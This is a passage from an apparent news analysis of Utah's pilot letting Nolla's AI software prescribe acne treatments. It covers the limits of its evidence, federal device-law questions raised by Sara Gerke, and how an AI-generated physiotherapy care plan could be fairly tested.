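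Treating acne may be a better-defined task than renewing a heart drug, because a photograph can show acne but not the failing kidneys that can make a heart drug unsafe. Nolla's software can choose only from treatments approved in advance, and the pilot excludes severe acne and oral medicines, so most mistakes should do little harm. The main danger is a rash that looks like acne but needs different care. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this would be weak evidence if they judged from the same photographs as the software.

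The first 100 patients are also too few to rule out uncommon errors. If the software made a serious mistake in 1 patient in 100, there would be about a 37% chance that none of the first 100 was affected. In that case, physicians would see no warning before the software began to prescribe alone.

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. She asked whether Nolla's program is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed the FDA's permission before the pilot began. These questions will arise more often as Utah approves more uses. The state has asked the Medical Licensing Board to help assess about 40 further proposals and is considering long-term approaches that include a supervised "digital residency" for AI.

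A care plan is harder to test than either kind of prescription. Two good physiotherapists might give the same woman different exercises, change them at different times and both succeed, so how closely the software's plan matches a physiotherapist's would be a poor measure of its quality. A useful trial would compare the symptoms of women who had followed the software's plan for several months with those of women who had followed a physiotherapist's.
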